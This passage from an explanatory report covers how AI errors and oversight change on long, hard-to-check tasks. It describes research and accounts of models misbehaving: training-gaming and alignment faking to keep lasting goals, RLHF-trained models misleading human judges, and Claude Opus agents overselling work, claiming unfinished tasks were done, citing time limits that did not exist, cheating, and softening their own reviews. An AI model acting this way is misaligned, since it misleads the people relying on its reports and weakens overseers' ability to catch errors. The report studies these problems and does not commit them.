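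The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, MMLU's general knowledge questions, real programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about disconnection repeatedly, it gave a different response almost every time.

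Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Errors were clearly less consistent in the longer attempts, though accuracy was similar in both groups. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is struggling, not only a cause of erratic results.

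Larger models didn't reliably make more consistent errors. Among the Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became more consistent with size, while errors on the hardest questions stayed as inconsistent or became slightly more so. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

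Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten independent attempts lowers the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.13. Most of the remaining error is bias, which further attempts can't reduce. Averaging works for answers to questions, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending a message to the police.

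Hägele and colleagues consider the results evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI systems steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained them to have. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the measure

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that error incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It measures only the share of error that is inconsistent, so a model that makes almost no errors can still score high. In the programming example, an agent that passes every test 99% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.99. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, which is perfectly coherent by this measure.

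The researchers accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the paper. He described the link between inconsistent errors and model size as complicated, but the link with task length as "extremely robust".

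RobertM also argues that a model secretly pursuing a harmful goal could seem friendly and erratic while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want, so the measure would count its behaviour as bias. That is true only if the tests bring the behaviour out, and 30 attempts at a benchmark question would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it.

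The finding about length also has critics. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. A commenter on RobertM's post considered the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more ordinary mistakes, so the share of errors that are inconsistent rises unless deliberate misbehaviour rises as well.

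The programming measure also misses some variation, because it counts a test that fails on every attempt as bias even if the code is wrong in a new way each time. Repeated runs of METR's tasks showed that agents are often quite consistent in whether they pass or fail. So the finding that errors vary more as length increases can help decide when to repeat a run, but it's weak evidence about what goals very capable AI systems will have.

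### Training on long-term goals

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects long tasks to become dangerous for a different reason. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he worries about training that rewards a model for influencing the world over a long period. A developer might, for example, train a model to run a company. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any goal a company has, so this training would reward the model for seeking them.

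The argument has three more steps. Doing well over a long period requires a model to plan and act consistently towards lasting goals, so enough of this training is likely to produce a model with such goals. Most models with lasting goals would try to keep them, which gives them a reason to behave well during training whatever the goals are. Once a model behaves well for that reason, rewarding good results no longer changes its goals, because the results are already good.

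In early 2024, Hubinger considered three routes to misaligned goals and gave this one the highest chance of being a catastrophic problem, 20–25%. In November 2025, Hubinger still found it the most worrying, but thought it had barely begun because developers did little training of this kind. They seemed to be heading towards it, however. Vending-Bench only tests how well a model runs a simulated business, but a developer who trained models on something similar would be rewarding them for gathering resources.

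This prediction is compatible with the results of Hägele and colleagues, because their experiments measured models from 2025 on tasks that last one session, while Hubinger describes what a later kind of training might produce. The prediction and the results suggest different precautions. Repeated runs help against erratic agents, but an agent with a lasting goal would pass a repeated test by behaving well each time. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately build small models that have this problem, so that they can study it where they already know it is present.

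Hubinger treated overseeing systems smarter than people as a separate problem that nobody had yet faced. People could still understand what current models did by reading the transcripts. Help from another model was useful with some long transcripts, but only because the agent had taken so many actions. In this report's terms, Hubinger thought oversight in 2025 was hard because of length and would later become hard because of depth.

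A year later, that boundary is less clear. Few people could have judged the Riemann hypothesis proof by reading it. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, concludes that existing methods still mostly work well, but it identifies more than twenty ways they could get worse. For example, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and future ones may reason in a form that people can't read.

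### Errors that survive training

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, so their models' training probably rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards something else, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. On deep work, reviewers' mistakes can cause training to reward the wrong answers. If reviewers reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, a more capable model will learn to give it more reliably.

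Bowkis and colleagues base their argument about automated safety research on this problem. They imagine AI agents doing most of the research meant to establish whether the next, more powerful model is safe. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, they argue, the research could contain serious errors that reviewers miss, and the developer could confidently release a dangerous model. They give five reasons why these errors would be harder to find than errors in human research.

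Their first reason is optimisation pressure. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 18%. They would miss 41 errors instead of 50, so the training has helped, but anyone who assumed they still caught half would expect them to miss only 25.

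Agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague would not, such as giving away the purpose of a test in its file name. Reviewers might not think to look for these mistakes, even when they are simple to correct. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to repeat one another's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Agents can also produce far more research than people can, which makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another and pressures reviewers to hurry. A solution for superintelligent AI may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

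The volume of research is a problem of length, but it also worsens a problem of depth, which is how to combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and it has a 10% chance of being false, all ten could be wrong together 10% of the time. Each paper might pass a careful review, because the mistake lies in how someone combines their conclusions. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't solve this, since a person or an AI system still has to combine the correlated answers.

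This argument is theoretical, and most of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment that supports the point about optimisation pressure. It tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models on people's judgements. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long passage and 18 points for programming problems.

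Those models are old, but similar effects have appeared since, such as when the debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge and when Google accidentally penalized written reasoning.

This kind of misbehaviour isn't limited to deep work. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment were short of time, and some had a long passage to search. Training can reward errors that a reviewer misses, whether the reviewer hurried or lacked the knowledge to see them. A developer could address hurry by giving reviewers an hour per answer and seeing whether they still approved the wrong ones. But when reviewers lack knowledge that nobody available has, there is no better verdict to compare theirs with.

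### Large tasks that are hard to check

Some work is both long and hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving such work to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt found that the models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. This is one user's account, with no count of how often each problem occurred, and Greenblatt used the models for harder and more independent work than most people do.

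In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several jobs at once, so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, the model said it hadn't.

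Length seemed to contribute to the unfinished work. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and the problem tended to appear after 500,000 to 700,000. The models were also more likely to skip difficult parts where a failure wouldn't be obvious. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, the models doing the task sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist. Since Greenblatt's tasks were usually both large and hard to check, we can't tell from these observations how much each contributed.

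Greenblatt saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, in more than half of the attempts on some kinds of very hard task. In one case, several agents worked separately on improving a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to combine their methods. One method was obviously cheating. The model that combined them identified the cheating immediately when asked, but hadn't mentioned it before then, so Greenblatt wasted time refining a combination that included the fake result.

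AI reviewers helped, but the reports they read could mislead them. Some accepted an agent's excuses or its account of what it had achieved. They did better when told what to look for, but occasionally they still accepted such claims after Greenblatt had told them to look for the kind of cheating the agent had done. A run that cheated could also get a better review than an honest one because it looked more successful, even though it accomplished less. When agents chose the instructions for their own reviewers, the reviews were sometimes less critical. With problem-specific prompts and checks, Greenblatt resolved about 80% of one problem and about half of a related one.

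Greenblatt suspects that the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where looking successful earns nearly as much reward as succeeding. On this view, the models have habits that make their work look good, rather than a hidden plan. Greenblatt acknowledges that some of the failures could also come from lack of ability. A model that leaves out a difficult step may not know how to do it.

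Others judge the same generation of models more favourably. Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned, and Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as its best-aligned model yet on almost everything it could measure. Greenblatt doubts that such measurements cover the hardest work a model can attempt. The problems were most common in that work, and what counts as hardest changes with each new model. Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less.

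Two commenters on the post disagreed with the diagnosis. One thought Greenblatt was too generous in blaming unconscious habits, since a model doing its best to get whatever training rewarded would also behave this way. Another argued that lack of ability could be the more serious problem because it is harder to notice. Developers might fix the visible overselling and still have models whose wrong answers to hard questions look right both to people and to the models themselves.

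Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Those forecasts cover work that is about as hard for future models, and about as hard to check, as Greenblatt's work was in 2026. Companies have a commercial reason to fix problems that their customers notice. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

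Asking an agent whether it followed every instruction exposed much of the unfinished work, and anyone can ask that after a long task. The question helps less if the agent finished everything but relied on a bad assumption it never questioned. A reviewer would then need to know the subject well enough to ask about that assumption.
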